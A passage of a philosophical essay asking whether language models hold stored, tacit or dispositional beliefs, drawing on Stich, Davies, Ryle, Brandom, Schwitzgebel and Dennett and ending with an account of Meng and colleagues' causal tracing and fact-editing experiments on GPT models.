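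Contradictory records cause a different problem. Suppose someone has the records *the street runs north–south* and *the street does not run north–south*. The first implies that either the street runs north–south or the moon is made of cheese. Combined with the second, this implies that the moon is made of cheese. Any other conclusion can be derived the same way, so a person with one contradiction in memory arguably tacitly believes everything. The representationalist can answer that only inferences people tend to draw should count, and nobody tends to draw this one. That seems right, but it does not help with 112, since people who know the digit rule do tend to use it.

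Both problems also arise for language models, although "quickly" is easier to measure there because a researcher can count the tokens a model writes before it answers. If the model writes out the sum of the digits and then "no", it seems to have formed its judgement about 112 while writing. If it says "no" immediately, it may have a stored record about 112 or may have done the sum inside its layers, and the researcher can't tell which from the answer alone.

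### The queen that came out early

The philosopher Daniel Dennett once heard the designer of a chess program criticise a rival program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent who accepted it could expect to chase the queen around the board. But the rival program contained no such rule, nor anything from which the rule quickly followed, so this belief, if it is one, is not tacit in the way beliefs about the number of planets are.

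Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, describes several ways a program could come to play like this. It might have a rule to bring out whichever piece it currently rates highest. Early in the game that is the queen, so the running program would set the goal *deploy the queen*. The goal would then be represented after all, although nobody would find it by reading the program before the game. Cummins sets this possibility aside as boring.

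In another version, the program evaluates moves for its weakest pieces first and turns to the queen only if it finds no good move for the others. Its designer meant this to hold the queen back. But the program scores moves partly by how aggressive they are, and few opening moves are aggressive, so it rejects all the other pieces' moves and turns to the queen too soon. Alternatively, the opponents may be part of the cause. The program might play for control of the centre with poor tactics, which good players exploit until only the queen can protect its knights.

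Cummins compares this last version to directions to his house that give only left and right turns and the number of houses to pass. The directions lead to the right address, but nobody could work out the address from them without following them through the streets or on a map. Similarly, the early queen moves result from the program's interaction with its opponents, and nobody could find a statement about them by studying the program alone.

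According to Cummins, even a program with the instruction "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen" would not believe that it should deploy its queen early. It would execute the instruction without representing it, much as a rubber band stretches when someone pulls it. A belief must at least be a representation that the system can use as a premise in reasoning and revise in light of evidence. The program's record of where the pieces stand might meet these conditions, but the instruction does not, because the program cannot consider whether the instruction is good advice.

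Cummins's answer to such cases, that the program does not believe it, preserves representationalism. It is easy to accept for a chess program but harder for people. Imagine a woman who always sits near the exit, gets restless when she can't, and has never thought about it. Her friends say she thinks it is safer there. If the representationalist agrees with them merely because she behaves like someone who believes it, the theory no longer depends on what is stored in her head and has become dispositionalism or interpretationism. If the representationalist disagrees, they must accept that some of what people ordinarily call beliefs are not beliefs.

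Language models may have many habits of this kind. Suppose a chatbot advises users to see a doctor about every ache. A user might reasonably say that it thinks all pain is dangerous. But training could have produced the habit without storing that claim or any other that implies it. The chatbot may even deny that all pain is dangerous if asked.

### Can anyone test where the line falls?

Schwitzgebel also objects that the line between core and tacit beliefs may be impossible to find. Cynthia might store the belief that there is beer in the fridge and use other knowledge to derive that there is Lucky Lager there, or the reverse. She might also store both beliefs, or derive both from something else. She would say and do the same things in each case. Researchers could look for extra activity in the parts of her brain that handle inference, but those parts might be active for many other reasons.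 Schwitzgebel concludes that the distinction is "a useless posit of a fake difference".

Experiments on a model can do better, as with the question of which belief sent Cynthia to the fridge. Suppose researchers alter a model's weights so that it says "Perth" when asked for the capital of Australia, and then ask it whether the capital is on the coast. If the model derives its answer from a record of which city is the capital, the answer should change from no to yes. If it has a separate record that the capital is inland, the answer should stay the same. Giving the record a new value is more informative than deleting it, because a deletion could make the model fail at both questions simply by damaging the model.

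The test can mislead if the researchers changed only how the model replies to one sort of question and left the record behind it intact. The answer about the coast would then stay the same too, and they might wrongly conclude that it had a record of its own. So the test gives good evidence of derivation when a change spreads, but only weak evidence of separate storage when it doesn't. The answer about the coast might also become less confident without reversing. In that case there may be no sharp line between stored and derived beliefs, which would give Schwitzgebel's view experimental support.

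Ludwig, in *Dispositionalism, Yay!*, a set of lecture slides on Schwitzgebel's paper, goes further and asserts that the distinction "has no purchase" in language models, on the grounds that all their outputs come from one undifferentiated space of parameters (weights). But outputs that come from the same set of weights could still depend on different parts of it. All of a person's answers come from the same brain, and damage to different parts of it has different effects. Experiments are needed to find out whether some weights matter to answers about Canberra and not to others.

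The distinction matters a good deal to engineers who want to correct a mistake in a model. If the model's other answers follow from the mistaken record, the engineers only need to fix that record, but if each answer has its own record, they have to find and fix them all. Schwitzgebel says the distinction has no practical importance, which is probably true for Cynthia's friends.

### Which information counts as belief

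A mind's contents can be sorted by more than whether they are recorded or derivable. In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, Stich (1978) examined information that helps to produce beliefs but seems not to be believed itself. English speakers can tell whether a sentence is grammatical, usually without being able to say how. Suppose their minds use stored rules of English grammar to do this. Intuitively, most speakers do not believe those rules. Stich calls such states *subdoxastic*, meaning below the level of belief.

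He proposes two features that distinguish beliefs from subdoxastic states. First, people can normally become conscious of what they believe and report it. Second, beliefs are "inferentially promiscuous", meaning that almost any belief can help to produce almost any other, given suitable other beliefs. Subdoxastic states have only a few, specialised effects.

A linguist and an ordinary speaker illustrate the second mark. Suppose both their minds use a certain grammatical rule, but only the linguist believes that English has this rule. Both learn that if English has the rule, Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. Only the linguist can conclude that he is, although the speaker's mind uses the rule in every conversation.

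Stich also discusses an experiment by E. H. Hess, who showed men two almost identical photographs of a girl. In one, Hess had enlarged her pupils. The men regularly found her more attractive in that photograph but could not say why. Some might have noticed the pupils if asked about them. Stich thinks such a question would start a process that forms a belief, perhaps with the help of the information already influencing their preference, whereas asking a woman for her mother's maiden name brings up a belief she has had all along. Before forming the belief about the pupils, one of these men might learn that the girl's earlobes are also larger in that photograph and still not conclude that several of her features are larger.

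The philosopher Gilbert Harman thought that even such low-level information counts as belief, because people infer how far away things are from information on the retina, and inference always runs from beliefs to beliefs. Stich accepts that perception may involve inference but rejects the assumption that only beliefs can take part in it. He adds that states with wide effects would still differ importantly from states with narrow ones, whatever people call them.

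Inferential promiscuity is a more useful test for language models than consciousness, because there is no agreement on whether models are conscious. A researcher can tell a model that Maria wins a prize if Canberra is the capital of Australia and that Tom wins it otherwise, then ask who wins. The researcher can invent any number of similar conditions that were not in the model's training data. If the model uses the fact about Canberra correctly in all of them, that fact is widely available to its reasoning, whether or not it is a core belief. By contrast, the false capitals that Tian and Rizoiu taught their models by repetition dominated the models' direct answers but had little effect in the game. By Stich's standard, they were closer to subdoxastic states than to beliefs.

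### One cause behind many answers

In 1990, the philosopher Martin Davies proposed a condition that a system's internal workings must meet for it to have tacit knowledge. He wanted something between explicit knowledge of a rule and mere conformity to it. A system has *explicit* knowledge of a rule if it contains a statement of the rule and consults it. It merely *conforms* to a rule if its behaviour fits the rule. Conforming is a very weak condition, because the same behaviour can fit many different rules. The philosopher W. V. Quine had raised this objection against Chomsky in 1970, asking what makes one set of rules the one speakers use, and not another that fits equally well, if they cannot state their rules.

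Davies's answer is that the rules must match the causes. Suppose that two programs answer questions about landmarks. Program A has a list of six questions with an answer beside each, three about the Eiffel Tower and three about the Brandenburg Gate. Program B works out which landmark a question is about and then consults a list of only two entries, Eiffel Tower–Paris and Brandenburg Gate–Berlin. They give the same six answers. Now an engineer opens each program and changes one "Paris" to "Rome":

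| Question | Program A after the change | Program B after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Which city is the Eiffel Tower in? | Rome | Rome |
| Where do I go to climb the Eiffel Tower? | Paris | Rome |
| Which city has the Eiffel Tower as its best-known sight? | Paris | Rome |
| Any of the three Brandenburg Gate questions | Berlin | Berlin |

In Program B, a single entry caused all three answers about the Eiffel Tower. Davies calls a shared cause like this a *causal common factor*. Program A is a lookup table with a separate cause for each answer, so it has nothing corresponding to the general fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. With 100 landmarks and 20 ways of asking about each, A would need 2,000 entries, while B would need only 100 and a way of recognising the landmarks. If A's list were long enough, we couldn't distinguish the programs by asking ordinary questions, but we still could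 by making the engineer's change.

Program B keeps its common factor in a list that a programmer can read, so its knowledge is explicit as well. Davies's condition does not require a readable list, and a tangle of wires that did the same job would also satisfy it. Whether a system meets the condition also depends on which pattern of answers is being considered. B's answers about the Eiffel Tower have a common cause, but if B had another entry for the Louvre, nothing in the program would connect the two as sights in Paris.

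A more exact test for tacit belief is to change a stored record and see which answers change with it. Suppose a system answers yes to "Are there fewer than nine planets?", "fewer than ten?" and "fewer than eleven?", and all three answers depend on one record of the number eight. Changing that record to twelve should turn all three to no. If each answer has to be changed separately, the system stores the answers as a list.

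### Applying the condition to language models

Davies himself thought most neural networks would fail. He required inputs with similar meanings to share a property that sends them down the same causal path, and networks with distributed representations seemed to lack one. For example, "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee" produce somewhat different patterns of activation, with no fixed part that stands for coffee in both.

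In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, the philosopher Céline Budding argues that language models can meet a weaker requirement. The models represent words with similar meanings as similar lists of numbers, and Budding proposes that this similarity is enough to send related inputs down similar paths, even if they have no identical part.

Similarity alone is not enough. "Paris" and "Berlin" occur in similar contexts, so their lists will be similar, yet a model has to treat them differently when someone asks about the Eiffel Tower. The case therefore depends mostly on what happens when researchers intervene on a model. Budding relies on a 2022 study in which Kevin Meng and colleagues edited the weights of GPT-J, an early language model, so that it would place the Eiffel Tower in another city. The edited model usually gave the new city even when the question was rephrased, and most of its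 unrelated answers stayed the same. This resembles Program B more than Program A. After one such edit placed the tower in Berlin, the model described passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way there, which suggests that it could use the new location in at least some further inferences.

Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Some edits failed to spread to rephrased questions, and others changed answers they should not have. The same weights can take part in many processes, so a common factor may have no clear boundary, and it might be spread over several layers. In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues found that editing other places worked about as well as editing the places where Meng's method located the fact. A successful edit therefore does not show where the model had stored the fact.

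Budding's use of "tacit" could mislead here. On one reading, knowledge is tacit if it has a definite content that people can read off a system only with special tools. If the weights of GPT-J contain one structure with the content *the Eiffel Tower is in Paris*, and it drives all the relevant answers, a representationalist will say that this structure is a record and that the belief is explicit, though hard to read. So evidence that a model meets Davies's condition for a single fact does not favour tacit belief over core belief, and may even support Presence.

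A mechanism can also meet Davies's condition without meeting Stich's. A single mechanism could make a model's verbs agree with their subjects in thousands of sentences but be useless for reasoning about grammar. It would be a causal common factor and still be subdoxastic. To show that a model believes, in Stich's sense, that Canberra is the capital, researchers would have to find a common factor that also affects the bet, the flight and Maria's prize.

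### Tacit belief and tacit understanding

A tacit belief has a definite proposition as its content, even though the believer has no separate record of that proposition. For example, *there are fewer than eleven planets* is true or false, it follows from a particular record, and someone can write it down before anyone asks about it.

Tacit understanding is know-how and has no such content. Observers can describe it in propositions, but usually in several ways, none of which is uniquely right. Stich similarly notes that if people insisted on calling subdoxastic states beliefs, they would often be unable to say *which* beliefs they were.

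Suppose the traveller who wants to see the Australian capital asks a model how long to stay, and it suggests two days. The model might have a record that visits usually last two days, or it might quickly derive this from records of the main sights and how long each one takes. Either way, it had a belief about the length of the trip, explicit in the first case and tacit in the second. But it might instead have a feel for itineraries, acquired from thousands of travel guides, that produces "two days" for Canberra and "five" for Sydney. Someone could sum this up as *Canberra has less to see*, *visitors to Canberra are usually passing through* or *short trips suit small cities*. The model might agree with all three when asked, without having used any of them to plan the trip.

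## Tacit understanding and the pragmatist account of belief

Philosophers who think belief depends more on skill and conduct than on stored statements are often called pragmatists, but the name covers two separate claims.

One claim is that belief is mainly a matter of conduct. In the nineteenth century, the Scottish philosopher Alexander Bain tied belief to readiness to act, and the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce later described beliefs as habits that guide action. On this view, a man who says the ice will bear his weight but refuses to step onto it does not fully believe what he says. The other claim is that knowing *how* comes before knowing *that*, in the sense that people can use the facts they know only because they have skills that are not themselves knowledge of facts. The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle and the Americans Hubert Dreyfus, John Searle and Robert Brandom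 defended versions of this claim.

Someone can accept the pragmatist account of belief without thinking that all knowledge of facts rests on skill. *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2017) lists Fodor among the philosophers who give choice and action at least as much weight in belief as sincere assertion, but Fodor thought that stored sentences produced the action. Someone could also hold that all knowledge of facts rests on skill but reject the pragmatist account, because they think people believe whatever they sincerely say.

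### Ryle's regress

Ryle opposed the idea that people act intelligently only if they first consider a proposition about how to act, such as a rule or a maxim. Ryle (1946), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, imagines a good chess player who tells a bad one every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The bad player memorises them all but still plays badly, because he does not see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it.

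Ryle's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that to do anything intelligently, a person must first consider a proposition about how to do it, and must consider it intelligently.
2. Considering a proposition is itself something that people do, well or badly.
3. So before considering the first proposition, the person must consider a second one, about how to consider the first.
4. The second proposition requires a third, and so on without end.
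5. Nobody can get through an endless series before acting, so nobody ever acts intelligently.
6. People do act intelligently, so the supposition is false.

In 2001, Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowledge of facts. They took Ryle's regress argument to need the premises that people who do something always use their knowledge of how to do it, and that people who use their knowledge of a fact always contemplate that fact. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* explains, they replied that the first premise is plausible only for intentional actions. A clown who tumbles on purpose uses knowledge of how to tumble, but a clumsy person who trips does not. The regress therefore continues only if people also contemplate facts intentionally, and often they don't. In Carl Ginet's example, someone leaving a room automatically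 turns the knob and pushes the door, using their knowledge that this opens it. If "contemplating" includes whatever goes on automatically in such a case, it takes no know-how, and the regress stops.

In *Against intellectualism*, Noë (2005) answers that people might contemplate propositions intentionally but unconsciously. They might, but that gives us no reason to think they do it every time they open a door. A better way to revive the argument is to stop relying on intentions. A driver who remembers to check the blind spot does something intelligent even if she did not decide to remember. Picking the right fact to use at the right moment can also be clever or stupid, however automatic it is, and the bad chess player does it badly. *Problems with Intellectualism*, a paper on Stanley's later work, argues that automatic mechanisms of the kind he uses to stop the regress cannot give an adequate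 account of skilful action. Stanley argues against Ryle that if using a fact always took a further skill, using a skill should too, and Ryle would face a regress of his own.

Both sides therefore need something that works without further guidance. Ryle's argument refutes the view he described, that people always consult an instruction before they act intelligently, but it does not refute a theory like Fodor's, in which stored propositions guide action automatically. In the spreadsheet example, the rule that doubles column A is part of how the program runs, so the program needs no further instruction to apply it.

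Ryle uses a puzzle from Lewis Carroll to make the same point about reasoning. A pupil understands the premises of an argument and its conclusion but doesn't see that the conclusion follows. His teacher adds the proposition that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts this too but still doesn't see that the conclusion follows. Adding more propositions won't help, because he lacks the ability to infer one proposition from others.

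Language models need such abilities too. Suppose a travel company gives a chatbot the instruction "Recommend the capital to first-time visitors", and a user writes that she has never been down under. The chatbot has to recognise that she is a first-time visitor to Australia. The company could add an instruction about the phrase "down under", but the chatbot would then have to recognise when that instruction applied. At some point its layers must turn the text into a suitable answer without relying on another instruction. So a model cannot consist only of stored statements, but it could still store *Canberra is the capital of Australia* and use its abilities to apply it.

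Stanley and Williamson would count these abilities as knowledge of facts. Their view has trouble with a person who watches a swimmer, hears an instructor say "That is a way in which you could swim too", and believes it. She now knows a true proposition about how to swim, but she may still be unable to swim. Defenders of the view answer that a swimmer knows such a proposition in a distinctively practical way. Critics suspect that knowing it "in a practical way" just means having the skill. The philosopher Carlotta Pavese has tried to clarify the idea by comparing a practical way of knowing to a computer program, which breaks a task into steps that the machine can carry out. If she is right, a model's tacit understanding of itineraries might count as knowledge of propositions, even if the model contains no sentence like *visitors to Canberra need two days*.

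### Skills in the background

Noë thinks a different regress argument succeeds. To grasp a proposition, a person has to understand the concepts in it. Understanding some concepts may consist in knowing further propositions, but this cannot be true of all of them. Grasping *red*, for example, more plausibly consists in being ready to apply the concept to red things. If so, even the content of a stored record that a flag is red depends on something the record's owner can do.

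Searle argued that people also need skills to understand whole sentences. The word "cut" has the same literal meaning in "cut the grass" and "cut the cake", but someone who cut the grass with a cake knife would have misunderstood the request. The speaker could add "and don't use a knife", but the listener would have to interpret that too, for instance by deciding whether it ruled out shears. In *Intentionality* (1983), Searle concluded that beliefs depend on what he called the Background, a set of abilities and habits that are not themselves beliefs.

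Dreyfus was more interested in experts. In the 1980s, he and his brother Stuart asked the chess master Julio Kaplan to play at about five seconds a move while adding up numbers spoken to him at about one per second. Kaplan still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. The Dreyfuses took this to show that an expert sees what to do without working it out from rules. The experiment makes it unlikely that Kaplan was consciously reasoning about his moves, but he could have been using stored information quickly and unconsciously.

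Today's chatbots have no trouble with "cut the grass" and "cut the cake", so something in them plays the role Searle gave to the Background. Neither Searle nor Dreyfus would have concluded that the chatbots understand these phrases. Searle argued separately that running a program is never enough for understanding, however good the answers. Dreyfus thought that human understanding depends on having a body, having needs, and being involved in the situations one deals with. *Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) notes that he criticised neural networks as well as programs that manipulate symbols. Someone who agrees with him could say that a model planning a day in Canberra has never been tired, lost or hungry, and has only learned how people write about such days.

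This is hard to reconcile with how well models handle everyday situations. If understanding that tourists need lunch required a stomach, a model trained on text should leave out lunch far more often than it does. A follower of Dreyfus could answer that the model's good sense comes from writers who had stomachs. That is probably true, but the origin of the ability does not show that the model lacks it. The follower could still insist that the ability is not *understanding*, but then the disagreement is no longer about what models can do.

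### Brandom's commitments

For Brandom, the most important know-how is the ability to give and ask for reasons. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), he argues that a parrot trained to squawk "red" whenever it sees something red would still lack the concept, because it would not know what follows from a thing's being red, such as that it is coloured and not green. People who assert that Canberra is the capital of Australia take on a commitment. They have to give reasons if challenged, accept what follows from the claim, and withdraw it if they cannot defend it. Other people may rely on the assertion and repeat it. Speakers keep track of each other's commitments much as players keep score in a game.

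Brandom also thinks that people often state explicitly what was already implicit in what they did. Suppose that whenever a clerk writes to a country's parliament, she looks up the capital and addresses the letter there. She treats the fact that a city is the capital as a reason to think that parliament sits there, although she has never said so. If she now says "Parliament sits in the capital", a colleague can object that the Dutch capital is Amsterdam but the Dutch parliament sits in The Hague. Nobody could challenge her habit this way before she put it into words.

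On this account, people are committed to the consequences of what they accept, even consequences they have not noticed. Someone who accepts that a number is divisible by 3 only if the sum of its digits is, and who knows that the digits of 112 add up to 4, is committed to 112 not being divisible by 3. This commitment differs from a tacit belief because it depends on what other people may hold the person to, not on how quickly the person could work out the answer.

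Writers who apply Brandom's ideas to language models reach different conclusions. Fenoglio argues that a model cannot undertake commitments, however capable it is, because it has no place in a practice where others could challenge and sanction it and where it would bear the consequences. Only the people using it have such a place, though Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give one to an AI system. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, think that Brandom's theory of meaning suits language models well. The theory explains the meaning of words through social norms and the inferences people make with them, so one can apply it without deciding whether a model has intentions. Arai and Tsugawa also think that models acquire some of these norms when developers train them on people's ratings of their answers.

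Both could be right, since a model's words might have meaning without the model being answerable for them. But a user can hold a model to its words within a conversation. If it tells her that Canberra is the capital and then books her a flight to Sydney for her trip to the capital, she can point out the conflict, and a good model will correct the booking. In a new conversation, the model usually has no record of what it told her, and having been wrong has no consequences for it. So the model has something like a commitment, but only in the context and only once it has made the claim.

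### Daniel and the working poor

Schwitzgebel's pragmatism is about conduct, broadly understood. For him, believing that plaid dungarees are hideous means being disposed to say so, to avoid buying them, to feel revulsion at the sight of them, and to think less of a friend's taste if the friend wears them. These dispositions hold only if nothing interferes, since someone might hide their opinion to spare the friend's feelings. Schwitzgebel calls this kind of view superficialism in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*. On this view, a person's patterns of behaviour, experience and thought settle what they believe, and their brain or mental architecture matters only because it supports those patterns. An alien built quite differently from us would share the belief about dungarees if it acted, felt and reasoned about them in the same way.

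A person's sincere statements and spontaneous reactions can suggest different beliefs. In *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, Schwitzgebel describes Daniel, a graduate student who sincerely says that low-paid workers deserve at least as much respect as the well paid. He defends this view against his right-leaning uncle and makes a point of tipping generously. But he spontaneously defers to doctors and engineers and not to people who serve food. He would usually see nothing wrong with a well-dressed man interrupting a poorly dressed customer in a shop, but he would find the reverse rude. When he tells a busser at a diner that clearing tables is just as valuable as writing philosophy, it sounds false to both of them.

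Some philosophers would say that Daniel believes what he sincerely asserts and that habit or emotion explains the rest of his behavior. Schwitzgebel thinks Daniel is somewhere between believing and not believing, like someone who is brave in some ways and cowardly in others. He would say that Daniel *judges* that the workers deserve equal respect, using "judge" for what people endorse on reflection and "believe" for how they generally live.

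His argument for this is practical. He thinks the facts allow us to use "belief" either way, so we should use this central word for what matters most, people's overall conduct. He also thinks that counting fine words as belief would be too easy on Daniel and on the rest of us. This gives us a reason to use the word his way, but no new information about Daniel's mind. A psychologist could accept every detail of the case and still prefer to use "belief" for stored records. Schwitzgebel also admits a drawback. If Daniel answered "sort of" when asked whether he believed in equal respect, he would give the wrong idea of where he stood.

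A model that says Canberra is Australia's capital but sends a traveller to Sydney when they ask for the capital is a little like Daniel. Schwitzgebel would hesitate to say that the model believes anything, because he thinks full belief also involves conscious experience. He suggests the term "belief*" for systems that behave like believers but may not be conscious. A model has the belief* that Canberra is the capital if it consistently says so when asked, often mentions it when relevant, rarely denies it or claims not to know, and draws further conclusions from it. These dispositions must also be fairly stable unless the model gets new evidence.

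In March 2025, Schwitzgebel thought that models met these conditions for common knowledge, such as the capital of France, but not in general. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it first said iron but ended with cobalt, the correct answer. Stronger models have since appeared, but a model can still fail to meet the conditions for a particular proposition. Tian and Rizoiu's models, for example, were at best in between believing and not believing their false capitals.

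If belief is a disposition, the model can believe* that Canberra is the capital before anyone asks, just as a glass is fragile before anyone drops it.

### Balzac's wedding and the chat game

Dennett also thought the pattern matters more than what lies behind it, but he cared most about prediction. He distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. Someone who takes the *physical stance* uses the laws of physics. Someone who takes the *design stance* assumes the thing will work as its makers intended, as most people do with an alarm clock. Someone who takes the *intentional stance* works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation and predicts that it will act rationally. For example, a thirsty animal that can see a pool will probably go to it.

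According to Dennett, anything whose behaviour people can predict reliably and extensively in this way really does have beliefs. These beliefs need not appear anywhere inside it, so his chess program could count as thinking it should get its queen out early. He also warned against attributing more than prediction requires. One can treat a thermostat as having a very simple belief that something is wrong, but not a belief about rooms or boilers, because it cannot distinguish these from other things.

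Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, take a similar approach when they ask when it makes sense for people to attribute understanding to a model. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, tried the intentional stance on ChatGPT 3.5. He asked where the novelist Honoré de Balzac got married, and it answered Berdychiv, in Ukraine. It then said that Balzac was not in Rome on his wedding day and that his bride was in Berdychiv too. When he asked where Sally should go if Balzac was her favourite author and she wanted to see the town where he married, it recommended Berdychiv. Frankish thinks the only way to predict these answers was to attribute to the model the belief that Balzac married there.

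However, all the answers came from a single conversation, so once the model had mentioned Berdychiv, its later answers could draw on the name in its context. In another trial, it placed the wedding in Paris. The test is good evidence that the model treated Berdychiv as the place of the wedding throughout that conversation, but weak evidence that it had settled on Berdychiv beforehand.

Frankish credits models with millions of beliefs but only one basic desire, to play what he calls the chat game. The player receives text and has to reply as a cooperative human speaker would, which means being informative, truthful, relevant and clear. Frankish sees no reason to think a model wants to inform or comfort anyone, because it has no needs that communication would serve. He concludes that it does not really assert anything, although it has beliefs, such as that Balzac married in Berdychiv. Brandom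 would find it hard to accept a believer that asserts nothing, because he explains belief in terms of the commitments people undertake when they assert things.

Frankish attributes a wider range of desires to people than to language models, partly because people's words are connected to much else that they do. This contrast is weaker for language agents, which can also search for flights and book them. If an agent tries another airline when the first has no seats, it is useful to suppose that it wants to find the traveller a flight. Frankish could still object that the agent has no needs of its own. But if attributions of desire are justified by helping us predict behaviour, the lack of needs should not be enough to rule them out.

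### Do the dispositions need a stored belief behind them?

Critics object that dispositionalists leave out what causes behaviour. When Cynthia walks to the fridge, tells a friend there is beer in it, and is surprised to find it empty, one belief seems to have caused all three. If her belief is just the pattern of things she would say, do and feel, it is hard to see how the belief could cause them.

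In *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, Moore and Botterill (2023) argue that most beliefs have no typical pattern of behaviour. Socrates believed that his cup contained hemlock, and he drank it. People who believe that it is 6.30 in the morning may jump out of bed or go back to sleep, depending on whether they have a train to catch. Someone who believes that Napoleon died on St Helena may never act on that belief except in a quiz. Moore and Botterill conclude that a belief is stored information, and that what people do with it depends on their other beliefs, desires and situation.

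Schwitzgebel can reply that the relevant dispositions already take these other states into account. Socrates acted as one would expect of a man who believed the cup contained poison and was willing to die. Dispositions to draw inferences count too, so even the belief about Napoleon has a pattern, which includes concluding that he did not die in Paris. The full pattern for any belief is endless, but people can recognise new parts of it without a list. Moore and Botterill compare this to defining the distance between two places by the travel time by each means of transport. The times depend on the distance, and they think the dispositions depend on the belief in the same way.

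Moore and Botterill also object that the label "in between" hides important differences. In one of Schwitzgebel's examples, Ben reads an email saying that a bridge on his way to work is closed, then drives towards it the next morning. Moore and Botterill suggest that he stored the news but failed to retrieve it while half asleep. In another example, Antonio feels sure in church that there is a higher power but does not defend religion in debates, and they suggest that he has conflicting beliefs. A reminder would probably make Ben turn round, but it would not settle Antonio's mind. A dispositionalist can tell the two men apart by including these reactions in the description of each, but that does not explain why they react differently. The suggestions about storage do explain it.

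Schwitzgebel (2022), in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, agrees that something inside people explains their dispositions, but denies that it must be a representation with the same content as the belief. Something in the brains of extraverts makes them outgoing, but nobody insists that it must be a switch set to "E". Even if researchers found such a switch, being extraverted would still consist in being outgoing, and the switch would explain how people came to be that way. The same reasoning lets him accept Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's experimental evidence.

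Researchers may find something like a switch in a language model, perhaps a structure in the weights that affects every answer about the capital of Australia. A representationalist would say that this structure was the model's belief, and a dispositionalist would say that it caused the model to have the belief. In most cases they would still agree on whether the model believed that Canberra was the capital. But if a model had the structure and could not use it in any task, a representationalist might still say that it had the belief, while a dispositionalist would not. If a model instead did well in every task by putting the answer together from different pieces each time, a dispositionalist would say that it believed Canberra was the capital. A representationalist would first want to know whether the pieces included a record of that proposition, or at least of others from which it quickly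 followed.

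## What has been found inside models: facts in weights and activations

A record that exists before anyone asks has to be in the weights, since nothing else carries over from one conversation to the next. A large model has many billions of weights, none of them labeled, so researchers look for facts indirectly, by changing some of the weights and seeing which answers change.

### Layers that work like memories

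In each layer, after attention, a small two-stage network called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) reworks each token's list of numbers. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, took up an earlier proposal that MLPs work as memories. The first stage turns the incoming list into a pattern of activity, called the key, which depends on what the text is about. The second stage multiplies the key by a table of weights to produce another list, called the value, which the layer adds to the list it received. If the key stands for the Eiffel Tower, the value might carry the information that the tower is in Paris.

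One table can hold many pairs of keys and values. Suppose keys and values have only two numbers each. The key for the Eiffel Tower is (1, 1), the key for the Colosseum is (1, −1), and the values for Paris and Rome are (2, 0) and (0, 2). A table with four weights can store both locations. Each row of weights produces one number of the value:

| Weights | Eiffel Tower (1, 1) | Colosseum (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
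| First row 1, 1; second row 1, −1 | (2, 0), Paris | (0, 2), Rome |
| First row 0, 0; second row 2, 0 | (0, 2), Rome | (0, 2), Rome |

The second set of weights changes the stored location of the Eiffel Tower to Rome and leaves the Colosseum's unchanged, although all four weights are different. The two networks that Ramsey, Stich and Garon compared also differed in many of their weights. The table shows that one fact can be changed without changing any other even when many weights differ, so a memory can keep its facts separate without storing each one in its own place.

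The example works perfectly because the two keys are at right angles. Real keys overlap, so changing one value disturbs others. Meng and colleagues' editing method keeps the disturbance small by estimating from Wikipedia text how keys usually overlap. If W is the table, k the key and v the new value, the method replaces W with W + (v − Wk)uᵀ/(uᵀk), where u = C⁻¹k and C is that estimate.

### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

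To find out which layers of a real model supply a fact, Meng and colleagues ran the model on the same sentence in three ways, a method they call causal tracing. For the Eiffel Tower, it goes as follows:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in" and predicts "Paris". The researchers save all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that stand for the tower's name. The model loses track of what the sentence is about, and "Paris" becomes much less likely.
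3. In the restored run, they add the noise again but put back one saved activation, at one token and one layer. If "Paris" becomes likely again, that activation carried information the model needed.

They repeated the third run for each token and layer, using 1,000 facts and GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. The MLPs seemed to matter most at that token, where restoring their contribution recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

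The model retrieves this information surprisingly early. It processes each token using only the text up to that point, so its processing of "Tower" cannot use the words "is in", and the sentence could still be about the tower's height or architect. Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle layers retrieve remembered properties of the subject, and that attention in later layers carries them to the end of the sentence. If so, the model retrieves something more like an encyclopedia entry than a single sentence. That would be a problem for Specificity, the thesis that one particular belief produces the answer and closely related ones do not, although a later layer might still select the tower's location from the rest.

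To edit the fact, the researchers first have the model read "The Eiffel Tower" after 50 short random openings and average the keys it produces at the last token. They then search for a value that makes the model continue "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The search also penalises changes to how the model continues "The Eiffel Tower is a", so that the model still describes it as a tower. Finally, they change the weights of one MLP so that the averaged key produces this value.

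Meng and colleagues tested such edits on 10,000 statements. After editing, the models gave the intended new answer 99.8 per cent of the time, up from 22.2 per cent. Chalmers reports that a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome would also advise people to fly to Rome to see it. *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) reports that a later method, MEMIT, could edit up to 10,000 facts in a model.

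These results gave Presence its best early support. A change in the weights had a lasting effect on how the model handled one fact, and that change was in place before anyone asked about the tower. The travel advice also gave Kinematics some support, since the model had combined the new location with the user's aim. But an edit could have these effects without changing any record of the old location. A note saying "moved to Rome" stuck over an encyclopedia entry would mislead readers just as well as rewriting the entry.

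### Where a fact is and where to change it

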